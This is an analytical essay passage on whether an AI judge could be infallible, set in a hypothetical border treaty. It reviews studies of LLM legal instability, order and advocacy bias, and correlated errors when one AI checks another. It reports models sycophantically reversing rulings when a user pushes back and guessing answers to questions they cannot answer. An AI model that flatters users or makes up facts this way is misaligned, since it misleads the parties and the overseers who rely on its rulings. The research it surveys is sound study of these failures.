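Supporters of an infallible AI judge therefore need something like Dworkin's view, but it helps them less than they might expect. Dworkin conceded that two theories may fit the law equally well when a legal system is immature and has few settled rules, or when it covers only a limited range of conduct. He thought such ties would be very rare in the United States and Britain, but a single treaty between two hostile communities is much more like the systems where he expected them.

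When two theories fit equally well, a judge has to choose between them on grounds of political morality. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, explains that for Dworkin legal arguments are arguments of political morality, so his theory depends on there being right answers to most questions of value. On this view, an AI that never erred about the law would also have to be unerring about justice. That is more demanding than merely applying the rules, which was the appeal of using an AI. North and South may also disagree about justice even more than they disagree about water.

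### Three principles for one port

International law may not fill the gaps in the councils' treaty, because its principles about territory can conflict.

*Self-determination in territorial disputes before the International Court of Justice* (Suedi, 2023) describes how that court, the main court of the United Nations, decides who owns disputed land. The court gives priority to a boundary treaty between the two states. If there is none, it relies on agreements between the colonial powers that ruled before them, and failing that, on acts by which a state displayed its authority over the territory, often called effective control. The principle that new states inherit their colonial borders is called *uti possidetis juris*. The court's judgment in *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986) concerned an inherited border of this kind and also considered a role for equity, or fairness,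 as a method of interpreting the law.

Self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own future, is missing from the list. The court has called it one of the essential principles of contemporary international law, yet Suedi finds that the court's approach to territorial disputes does not allow for the wishes of the people who live there. When the court awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon in 2002, many of the Nigerians living there dreaded losing their connection to Nigeria. Suedi argues that the court should consider such people's wishes.

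North's claim to the district resembles an argument from inherited title, and South's resembles one from effective control. The court looks for acts of a state, so evidence that South's council had policed the port or collected fees there would help South more than evidence that its people built the port. A vote by the current residents might favour either side, or neither.

The court's existing ranking of these principles is open to dispute, which weakens the possible reply that an AI judge need only follow it. The court developed the ranking through its own decisions, and Suedi's article argues for changing how it decides. The court's judges also disagree about what the principles mean. *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* criticizes the court for not clearing up a confusion between *uti possidetis* and the African Union's principle of respect for borders. Yusuf reads the African principle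 as giving no preference to either legal title or effective control.

An AI that had read every judgment perfectly would still have to decide whether to follow the court's practice or accept the argument that the practice is mistaken. The councils could make that decision for it by writing their own ranking into the treaty, but they would then have settled much of the dispute themselves.

### An authority that cannot take anything back

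Even a judge that somehow met all these conditions would face a difficulty that the historian Brian Tierney found in the papacy. His *Origins of Papal Infallibility 1150-1350* (1972) argues that sovereignty and infallibility conflict. A sovereign pope is free to change what earlier popes decided, but if those popes were infallible, he is bound by whatever they defined as true, because it must still be true.

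According to Tierney, the people who first argued for papal infallibility wanted it to bind later popes. In 1279 Pope Nicholas III issued a decree endorsing the Franciscan friars' belief that in living without property they were following Christ and the apostles. Olivi, a Franciscan, expected that a false pope would soon try to revoke it. Around 1280 he argued that a true pope is an "unerring rule" in faith and morals, which would mean that Nicholas's successors could not revoke the decree. Tierney returned to the episode in *John Peter Olivi and Papal Inerrancy* (1985).

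Pope John XXII issued decrees that dissident friars thought contradicted an earlier pope's ruling, and they told him he had no power to contradict it. In *Quia quorundam* (1324), he rejected their claim that no pope may reopen what an earlier pope has defined, calling it "directly contrary to the truth". The Catholic Church adopted papal infallibility as dogma only in 1870, when a council declared that a pope's formal definitions are "irreformable", as *Does Papal Infallibility Actually Weaken Claims to Authority?* (2012) recounts.

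Tierney objects that an institution capable of error must be able to correct itself. In 1215 a church council ordered rulers to exterminate heretics, and in 1965 another council declared religious freedom a right. Defenders can reply that neither statement counts as infallible, but Tierney worries that belief in infallibility leads scholars to try to reconcile old pronouncements when they should be sorting the true ones from the false. He also noticed that the doctrine had an unintended effect on ordinary Catholics, who came to feel that if a pope were really certain of a teaching, he would have declared it infallible. Similarly, if an AI judge's rulings on the river were infallible, people might give little weight to its advice about the port.

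James Heft, in *The Historical Origins of Papal Infallibility*, finds the opposition Tierney draws artificial. John XXII regarded the friars' poverty as a matter of discipline, which a pope may change, and accepted that he could not change the articles of faith. So an authority can have fixed commitments in one area and be free to change its decisions in another. North and South could likewise make rulings about ownership permanent and leave the sluice timetable open to revision. Heft admits that the line between faith and discipline was hard to draw. The line between ownership and timetable would be hard to draw too, because in a dry month a change of timetable can take away most of the water that an ownership ruling gave.

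Suppose the developer updates the model. In its first year the judge ruled that the boundary follows the river's old bed, which puts a row of warehouses in South. Three years later the new version, given the same file, rules that the boundary follows the present channel, which puts the warehouses in North. At least one version is wrong. The councils could let the new version overrule the old one, which would concede that the judge had erred, or bind it to the old rulings, which would make any mistake in the first ruling permanent.

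They could also say that one of the versions was never the real judge. Olivi could say this of a pope, since he held that a pope who denied an established truth was pope "only in name and appearance". But if the first version was not the real judge, nobody could have known that in the first year, and after next year's update people may conclude the same about the current version. Someone would have to decide which version is genuine, and whoever does so has more authority than the judge.

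If the councils refused all updates, they would keep whatever flaws the first version had, and their judge's training would have ended before most of their disputes began. Supporters of premise 4 are likely to argue that later models will be better still, which implies that the present model makes mistakes.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that legal doctrine could become more brittle as AI agents take on legal roles, and also easier for those agents to reshape. Either could happen to the law governing the warehouses. The law cannot adapt if old rulings bind every later version of the AI judge, but without that constraint a software update can move a boundary overnight.

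Mistakes are easier to handle when a judge's rulings are final but not infallible. The councils can admit that the ruling was mistaken, leave the warehouses where they are for the sake of stability, and have the judge decide the next case differently. According to Tierney, medieval church lawyers thought of the pope in much this way, as a supreme judge in matters of faith who could still err.

### How anyone would know

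Hart's players can catch a bad scorer because they know the rule and saw the batsman stand still. North and South, however, would appoint an AI because they cannot agree on the right decision themselves. The further its abilities exceed theirs, the less they can rely on their own judgment to detect its mistakes.

The two sides could test an AI judge on disputes with known answers, such as old customs cases that both now regard as settled. A judge that errs in three of every 1,000 cases would still get 1,000 test cases right about one time in twenty, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If the district produced 10,000 rulings a year, that judge would get about 30 of them wrong. A longer test would rule out smaller error rates, but no test, however long, could show that the rate is zero. Old customs cases are also a poor guide to the boundary dispute, because people already know how they should come out.

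The judge's written reasons are not a reliable check on its decision because, as Posner warned, they may not be what produced it. A second AI could review the first. If each side built its own AI, as Shulman imagines, agreement between the two would be good evidence that neither developer had rigged the result, but weaker evidence that the result was correct, because systems that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake.

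Dworkin holds that a legal question can have a right answer even when nobody can demonstrate it. A judge that always found the right answer would be infallible about the law, but it might be unable to prove this to the losing side.

Suppose an AI judge awards the port to South in an eighty-page ruling, and North's best lawyers can find no flaw in its argument. There may be none. But the lawyers would also find no flaw if the judge were wrong and simply better at arguing than they are at spotting bad arguments. They therefore could not tell whether the judge was infallible or only persuasive. Whether North is owed reasons that it can accept for itself is a separate question.

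## Error and bias in AI judges

Nobody can prove an AI judge infallible, but researchers can count some of its mistakes. To do this directly, they need to know the correct answers, and a dispute that has divided three appeal judges has no agreed answer to check against. Many experiments therefore test only whether the ruling stays the same when somebody repeats the question, rewords it or puts the other side's argument first. If the question has a right answer, a model that gives conflicting rulings has been wrong at least once, though the test doesn't show which ruling was wrong.

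### A judge that sticks to precedent

In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent, while federal judges gave some weight to sympathy. Posner and Saran, who ran the test on GPT-4o, are less impressed by this result than supporters of AI judges might be. GPT-4o decided much as law students had when they took the same test in earlier research by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, and few people think that law students make better judges than judges do.

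In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) tried to make GPT-4o less rigid by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to take sympathy into account. It still acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner attributed this to models learning the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. Those opinions leave out much of what moves judges.

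Whether strictness is a fault depends on the job. Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote Posner and Saran, who defend the human judges because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, claims less freedom than that. If the law compels a bad precedent, Norton will "hold my nose and do it", but may add a footnote regretting the result, urge a higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand to settle.

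North and South would probably want a strict judge in the customs house, because each greatly fears a judge who sympathises with the other. They might regret having a strict judge for river disputes if the treaty always let the upstream side draw water first, because the judge would apply that rule in every drought until the councils changed it.

The experiment was also small. It used four versions of a single appeal, and the file contained the statute and the precedent. Posner's later choice-of-law test, in which the AI models made no mistakes, also supplied governing rules to apply. Perfect scores on tasks like these are a reason to trust a model with tariffs, but a much weaker reason to trust it with a treaty that requires "a fair line".

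Human judges set a standard that AI could beat. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), found that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily through a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order, so hunger may not explain the pattern.

### The same question, asked again

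James Shull, a Virginia judge, decided a hard custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) argue that leading models also decide hard cases partly by chance.

Researchers took 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and had a model condense each into five paragraphs with the names changed. They then asked three other models which party should win, giving each model the same text 20 times. They set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text, to zero, so in principle the answers should not have varied. Claude 3.5 still gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Small differences in how servers round numbers may be the cause, but outsiders can't check this.

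A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. This inconsistency is hard to catch because the losing party has no clear mistake to point to, and the reasons look respectable whichever side happens to win. Posner would keep people in charge of close calls for a related reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

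North and South could remove much of the noise by running every case 20 times and taking the majority verdict. But an eleven-to-nine split would still be close to a coin toss, and repetition does not help if the answer depends on the wording of the question.

In a 2024 insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because the parties disagreed about whether the word covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The answer did not determine the outcome. Newsom reasoned that models train on everything from novels to comment threads, so they should reflect how ordinary people use words. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) explains that legal scholars call using a model to interpret a legal text "generative interpretation".

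Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's idea on 138 hypothetical insurance disputes. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings with the same content. For example, they asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes", and whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was covered. Models reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. When asked in the plainest wording, three of the models each gave the same answer to every dispute, either "covered" or "not covered".

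Some of the wordings would confuse people too, especially those with a double negative. But when Purushothama and colleagues excluded the four most troublesome wordings, the models were still unanimous only a third of the time. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes.

Agreement with human readers was also inconsistent. GPT-4 did best when given the plainest wording, predicting the majority view of human readers 83% of the time, but only after the researchers calibrated its scores against the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought the sculptor was covered, but GPT-4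 strongly favored coverage.

An interested party can try different wordings of the prompt until the AI judge gives the result it wants, which critics call "prompt shopping". The two councils could prevent this by fixing the wording in the treaty. They would then argue over the wording as hard as they now argue over the boundary, because the wording can affect the result.

Most of those models had little training beyond the first stage, and all of them are old. Newer findings are more favorable. *Generative Gap Filling* cites several recent papers in which models accurately simulate human answers to legal tasks. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked chatbots what counts as "reasonable", a standard about as vague as the "fair rate" a treaty might set for the port. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026), the chatbots did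 well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

AI models' accuracy on legal questions with an answer key is high and rising slowly. On the October 2026 leaderboard of Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which covers a large set of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56% correct. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, had 87.03%. Some of the wrong answers may be due to faults in the test, and short exercises are a poor guide to how well a model would judge a dispute over a port. Still, the best model missed about one question in nine, which is well short of premise 4.

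### Having no stake and treating the parties alike

Edi Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that technology has no friends. If that is true of an AI judge, it shows only that the judge gains nothing by ruling for North or for South. The judge could still be biased, just as an examiner with no stake in who fails can mark more harshly at the end of a long pile and treat the last candidates unfairly.

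In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis gave 20 model set-ups 15 hard cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with an argument for either side. They then reran some of the trials with the order of the parties and arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of those trials, depending on the model, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models.

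Part of that is presumably the same randomness that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. Given the facts and no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro returned its usual answer about 90% of the time, so two runs on identical text could easily disagree in one case out of ten, and the 11% of its rulings that changed may have nothing to do with order. Reversing the order changed 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's rulings, which is harder to attribute to randomness. With its larger thinking budget, that model returned its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs should disagree in at most about 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 6% of cases. Unless the arguments themselves made the model's answers less consistent, order changed some of those rulings.

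The quality of the advocates mattered more. Suttle and Lillis had four models write the arguments, and three of those models also served as judges. Each advocate was assigned to a side at random, so each would have won half the time if advocacy had no effect on the judge. Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time when large commercial models judged, and over 90% of the time with the judge that advocacy affected most.

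A judge that no argument could move would be useless, so some of the advantage that better advocates have is healthy. They may have found better points of law. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having two copies of a model argue against each other, one of which had seen the real lawyers' arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though never by much, so legal content seems to matter somewhat and presentation probably matters too. If North can afford a better advocate than South, an AI judge with no loyalty to either side will still tend to favour North. The treaty might have to provide both sides with the same advocate.

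Sympathy can also bias AI judges, although GPT-4o ignored it in the war crimes appeal. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were modestly fairer than humans overall, with large differences between models and between runs, but had an elevated tendency to see people as more moral because somebody has wronged them. North and South each regard themselves as the victim of the last war, so this bias would favor whichever side told that story better. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors with assigned profiles held on to their first impressions. Some of their verdicts followed ideology or affinity with the defendant, so instructing a model to play a character can evidently also give it that character's loyalties.

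For contested regions, language may be the most important test of an AI judge. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024) collected 251 disputed territories and wrote multiple-choice questions about who owns each one, in the languages of the countries that claim it. For example, China, the Philippines and Vietnam all claim at least some of the Spratly Islands, and a model might name a different owner when asked in Chinese, Tagalog or Vietnamese, whereas a person who spoke all three languages would presumably give the same answer in each. Li and colleagues found many such inconsistencies, which they call geopolitical bias, and found that changing the prompt could also change a model's answers.

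The models in that study are several generations old, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But the cause remains, because people mostly live among others who write in the same language, and much of what they write about a border takes their own side. If North and South speak different languages, the councils would need to file every case in both and compare the rulings. A mismatch would prove that something was wrong, but matching rulings could still be unfair, because one community may have written far more about the district than the other.

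The assumption that an AI judge has no stake in a dispute may also be wrong. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inherently shape large language models. The model has no use for a port, but the company that trained it may have customers or regulators in North.

### Leading questions and guesses

A user has published chats in which Grok and ChatGPT came to agree with the user's plan for Palestine. This is weak evidence, because people rarely publish conversations in which a chatbot keeps disagreeing with them. The chats do illustrate a risk that Suttle and Lillis measured. They first had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the losing side only.

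Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, changed its ruling in 11% of trials when it received the argument in a new conversation. It did so in 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier decision, which made the argument read like a user pushing back. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models develop when developers train them to be helpful. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its ruling in about one trial in ten in both conditions, and GPT-5.1 changed its ruling less often when the conversation contained its earlier decision.

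Hearing both sides at once largely prevents sycophancy, since there is no single user to please. The danger for North and South would be any procedure that reopened a case with only one party present. If South's lawyers could privately ask the judge to reconsider its ruling on the port, some models would change it about half the time.

A judge also needs to recognise when it doesn't know. The AA-Omniscience test, described in HuggingLegal's *Gemini-3 Benchmarkathon*, asks models factual questions, some about law, without giving them documents or search tools. It penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, in *Gemini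 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

At those rates, if each model were asked 100 questions about the district's history that it couldn't answer correctly, such as who paid the masons in the port, GPT-6.2 Astra would make up an answer 59 times and Gemini 4 Argon four times. A working judge would have the case file, so the real figures should be lower, but the file will have gaps because the payroll burned. Where the records don't show who paid, the judge should say so and apply the burden of proof. A model can be cautious without losing much accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon came within 0.3 points of the top score on Vals AI's legal tasks.

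### A person who signs the award

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, and it was trained on more than 1,500 past awards. A human arbitrator makes the final decision. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that Bridget McCormack, who leads the association and was once chief justice of Michigan, is working on a decision-maker that would still make mistakes but would never be short of time for its cases. Posner suggests that AI may spread in private arbitration before it does in courts, because it promises much faster and cheaper rulings.

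Construction arbitration is about the most favourable setting for an AI judge, because the same few disputes between builders and clients recur, both sides have agreed to arbitrate, and past awards provide something close to an answer key. There is no archive of 1,500 awards for disputes over a hilltop shrine that two communities revere.

The human arbitrator is the safeguard, but the share of the AI's drafts that the arbitrator changes is an ambiguous measure of how well that safeguard works. If the arbitrator changes one draft in a thousand, the drafts may be excellent, or the arbitrator may have stopped reading them. The association could find out by including some drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the arbitrator corrects.

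### When two judges make the same mistake

Reading every draft carefully takes time, so a busy district might prefer to have a second AI do it. Suppose the first judge decides 100,000 cases and gets 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. A second, equally accurate judge decides every case again, and people settle the cases where the two disagree.

If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it also errs in 2% of the 2,000 cases that the first got wrong, so 40 wrong rulings (2,000 × 0.02) go unnoticed. People settle the 3,920 cases where the judges disagree. Only the first judge was wrong in 1,960 of these, and only the second in the other 1,960. If the second judge is a copy that makes exactly the same errors, the two never disagree, so no cases go to people and all 2,000 wrong rulings stand.

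This assumes that each case has one right answer and one wrong one, so that two mistaken judges always agree. It also assumes that people settle the disagreements correctly.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the judges err independently, and it can fail even when they have nothing in common. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 cases are easy and neither judge gets them wrong, but each errs in 20% of the 10,000 hard ones. Each judge's overall error rate is still 2%. But every error is in a hard case, where the other judge has a 20% chance of making it too, so 400 errors go undetected.

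| The second judge | Wrong rulings that go unnoticed | Cases people must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently, at 2% in every case | 40 | 3,920 |
| Errs independently, but only in hard cases | 400 | 3,200 |
| Is a copy with the same errors | 2,000 | 0 |

Models from different companies are neither fully independent nor copies of each other, and on some questions they disagree widely. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a test of five models, covering 158,388 decisions, on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can get full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9% of cases. If North brought GPT-5 and South brought Claude, the two models would often disagree about whether a side could leave an agreement that had become inconvenient.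 Carl Shulman's prediction that rival systems will give the same answer was about questions of fact, whereas these models disagree about what people owe each other.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that, in 500 split appeals, GPT-4o sided with the court that decided the case 53.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 52.9% of the time, hardly better than chance. If their choices had been independent, the two models would have agreed about half the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. These figures imply that when both models picked the same party, that party had won in court only about 54% of the time, so a second opinion from the other company's model added almost nothing.

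The court's majority may have been wrong in some of those cases, and the five-paragraph summaries may have biased both models in the same direction. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also suggest similar training as a cause. Shared material and similar training would also affect the district's two judges, which would read the same file and would have been trained on many of the same books.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners with Thai Bar Council training and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to bar exam questions. All 29 agreed where the grading rules prescribed everything. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two against one between reasonable readings, but 22 of the 26 models adopted the majority's reading or came close to it.

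Anyone who polled only the models would have seen a near-consensus and might never have learned that a trained examiner read the rule the other way. Selecting models for their agreement with a human panel makes this worse because it favors models that share the majority's reading. If two of the three people who vetted the district's judge read the river treaty as North does, South's reading could disappear from the results without anyone arguing against it.

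### The Horizon convictions

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts assume that a computer is right. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make them good. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, most of them brought by the Post Office itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010.

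English law had recently made such cases easier to win. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping this requirement, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. It was hard for subpostmasters to produce such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

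Horizon was also a case of shared error. Hundreds of prosecutions relied on the same system, so the convictions may have seemed to confirm one another when they did not. Many subpostmasters recall Post Office staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), brought by 555 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause false shortfalls, and that its early version was not "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more at once. The Act did not change the legal presumption that computers work correctly, but in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

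Defendants could rebut that presumption if they obtained the right records. A treaty that declared an AI judge infallible would remove that option, since no log could count as evidence that the judge had erred. North and South would be safer with a rule close to the one Parliament repealed, under which anyone relying on the system's output must show that it was working and hand over its logs and list of known faults.

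## Dividing land, trade and law when the parties' values conflict

Reviewers can use logs to find out whether an AI judge misread a tide table, but not to determine how much a hilltop shrine is worth compared with a port. North and South may disagree about that even if they agree on every fact in the file. Such disagreement can make a settlement easier. If North cares more about the port and South cares more about the river, each can give up the one it wants less, and a computer can work out the exchange. This stops working when one community will not trade something on the list for anything else.

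### Adjusted Winner

The best-known method for such exchanges is Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, introduced in the 1990s. Each side has 100 points and spreads them over the disputed items according to how much it wants each one. The two councils might hand in these lists:

| Item | North's points | South's points | Higher bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
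| Port | 30 | 20 | North |
| River | 15 | 25 | South |
| Hill, with the shrine | 35 | 40 | South |
| Customs house | 20 | 15 | North |

First, each item goes to the side that gave it more points. North gets the port and the customs house, which are worth 50 points to North. South gets the river and the hill, which are worth 65 points to South.

South is ahead, so it now transfers part of its share to North until the totals are equal. It starts with the hill, because the two bids are closest in proportion there. South bid 40/35 ≈ 1.14 times as much as North for the hill, compared with 25/15 ≈ 1.67 times for the river. South therefore loses only 1.14 points for each point North gains on the hill. If a fraction *x* of the hill moves to North, the totals are equal when 50 + 35*x* = 65 − 40*x*, so *x* is one fifth and each side ends up with 57 points.

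If the councils had cut every item in half, each would have had 50 points. The extra seven come entirely from the differences between their lists, so two sides with identical lists would gain nothing.

The procedure has also split the hill the shrine stands on, if not the shrine itself. North's fifth could be a strip of hillside or control of the whole hill for 73 days a year. Both amount to a fifth, but worshippers might care a great deal which one North gets.

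Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) set out the method's guarantees in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*. The result is equitable (both sides get the same number of points), envy-free (neither side would prefer the other's share) and Pareto optimal (no other division would make one side better off without making the other worse off). The method splits at most one item, and they prove that no other procedure with this limit is always equitable and Pareto optimal.

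These guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- Any item can be divided.
- The value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts.
- Both sides have an equal claim to the whole.
- Both sides report their points honestly.

The second assumption fails if the hill overlooks the port. A garrison on North's fifth of the hill could threaten South's ships, so that fifth might benefit North, and harm South, far more than the points reflect. The third assumption is a substantive judgement about the dispute. If the old land register shows that the whole district belongs to North, North will see an equal division as the loss of half its property. Adjusted Winner ignores the register, which is a serious defect where the law is clear, though it may be an advantage where the law has gaps.

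The method also treats each community as if it had a single set of preferences. Suppose a fifth of North's people farm along the river and would give it 55 points, with 25 for the hill and 10 each for the port and the customs house. To them, North's share is worth 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 points and South's is worth 75. These farmers would prefer South's share, even though the division is envy-free between the councils.

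This arithmetic doesn't need AI. An AI system might be more useful in drawing up the list of items, which can greatly change the result. Suppose North's 35 points for the hill consist of 30 for the shrine and 5 for the slopes, while South's 40 consist of 20 for each. If the shrine and the slopes are listed separately, North first wins the port, the shrine and the customs house, for 80 points, and South wins the river and the slopes, for 45. Moving the whole customs house to South then gives each side exactly 60. Both do better than before and nobody has to divide the shrine, although South loses it. Whoever writes the list therefore has considerable power over the outcome, even if the procedure that follows is neutral.

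### When the points are not honest

North can do better by lying if it knows South's points. Suppose it reports 21 for the port, 24 for the river, 39 for the hill and 16 for the customs house. It still narrowly outbids South for the port and the customs house, but its reported total for them is only 37, so South, with 65, seems to be much further ahead. The procedure now moves about 35% of the hill to North (37 + 39*x* = 65 − 40*x*). North ends up with about 62.4 points by its true values, and South with about 50.8.

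South is still above 50, and this is no accident. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest side always gets at least half of the total by its own values, whatever the other side reports. But South could lie too. If it expected North to be honest, it might report 29, 16, 36 and 19, just beating North on the river and the hill. If both councils lie in this way, each expecting the other to be honest, each wins the wrong things:

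| Reports | North receives | South receives | True points, North / South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Port, customs house, 20% of the hill | River, 80% of the hill | 57 / 57 |
| Only North lies | Port, customs house, 35% of the hill | River, 65% of the hill | 62.4 / 50.8 |
| Both lie | River, 80% of the hill | Port, customs house, 20% of the hill | 43 / 43 |

When both parties lie, they each do worse than if they had split everything in half, though the official record would show a fair result of 55.2 points each.

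Aziz and colleagues show that if both sides can lie about their values, there may be no pair of reports that both would leave unchanged, although there are always pairs from which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. Fully stable pairs do exist if one side can also break ties in its own favour. In those pairs, the two sides' combined true points are at least three quarters of what honest reports would have produced, and each side still gets at least half by its own values. These results assume that each side knows the other's preferences exactly, which hostile councils rarely do.

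AI could make this problem worse. A model given ten years of South's newspapers and council minutes might estimate South's points well enough for North to exploit them. The AI administering the procedure might instead use the same skill to detect and correct a false list from North. But the AI would then be deciding what North wants, and North's council would have a reasonable complaint if its list had been honest.

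### Real borders

People have used Adjusted Winner to settle divorces, but in politics they have mainly used it to analyse disputes. Aziz and colleagues cite published applications to the Spratly Islands, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and disputes over water. They also cite a finding that the agreement Israel and Egypt reached during Jimmy Carter's presidency was very close to what Adjusted Winner would have predicted.

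That finding concerns the Camp David talks of 1978, long before Brams and Taylor published the method. Neither government had submitted points, so researchers had to work out afterwards how much each side valued each issue. The close match suggests that skilled negotiators can find much the same exchanges without a formula. It is weaker evidence that the formula would work if negotiators knew their points would determine the outcome, because they would have a reason to misreport how much they valued each issue.

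Land raises a further difficulty because a country usually wants its share in one piece and attached to the territory it already has. In "Determining a Fair Border" (1983), the American mathematician Theodore Hill considered a disputed territory that borders several countries, each of which values its parts differently. He proved that, under certain conditions, the territory can always be divided so that each country gets a connected piece that adjoins its own land and is worth at least an equal share of the whole by that country's own valuation. For North and South, this would be at least half each. Hill's proof gave no method for drawing such a border, but the mathematician Anatole Beck supplied one four years later.

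One of Hill's conditions is that no single point of the territory has any value by itself. The theorem would be false without it, because if two countries each placed all the value on the same spot, such as a holy place, only one could have it and the other would get nothing it wanted. A real shrine has some floor area, so a mathematician could meet the condition by spreading the shrine's value over its floor, but the fair border might then run through the middle of the building.

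### What people refuse to trade

A sacred value is something a person refuses to trade for any material gain. Adjusted Winner requires such a trade from the start, because a council that gives the shrine 40 points and the customs house 15 has put them on the same scale.

South's council could try to protect the shrine by bidding 97 points on the hill and one on each of the other items. If North sticks to its honest list, it gets the port, the river and the customs house, for 65 points. South's 97 points are still far more than that, so the procedure moves about 24% of the hill to North. South is left with only part of the hill and none of the other items.

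Offering compensation might seem to be the obvious answer. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each person read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. A third of them, chosen at random, read the bare deal. Another third read the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Here are three of the six deals:

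| Group | Bare deal | Added benefit | Added concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of Judea and Samaria, the Israeli name for the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
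| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up their right to return to homes and land in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises, but only some thought that no benefit to their people could ever justify one. Ginges and colleagues call these people "moral absolutists". They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around four in five refugees. An added benefit reduced anger and support for violence among the other settlers and students, as an economist would expect, but increased both among the absolutists.

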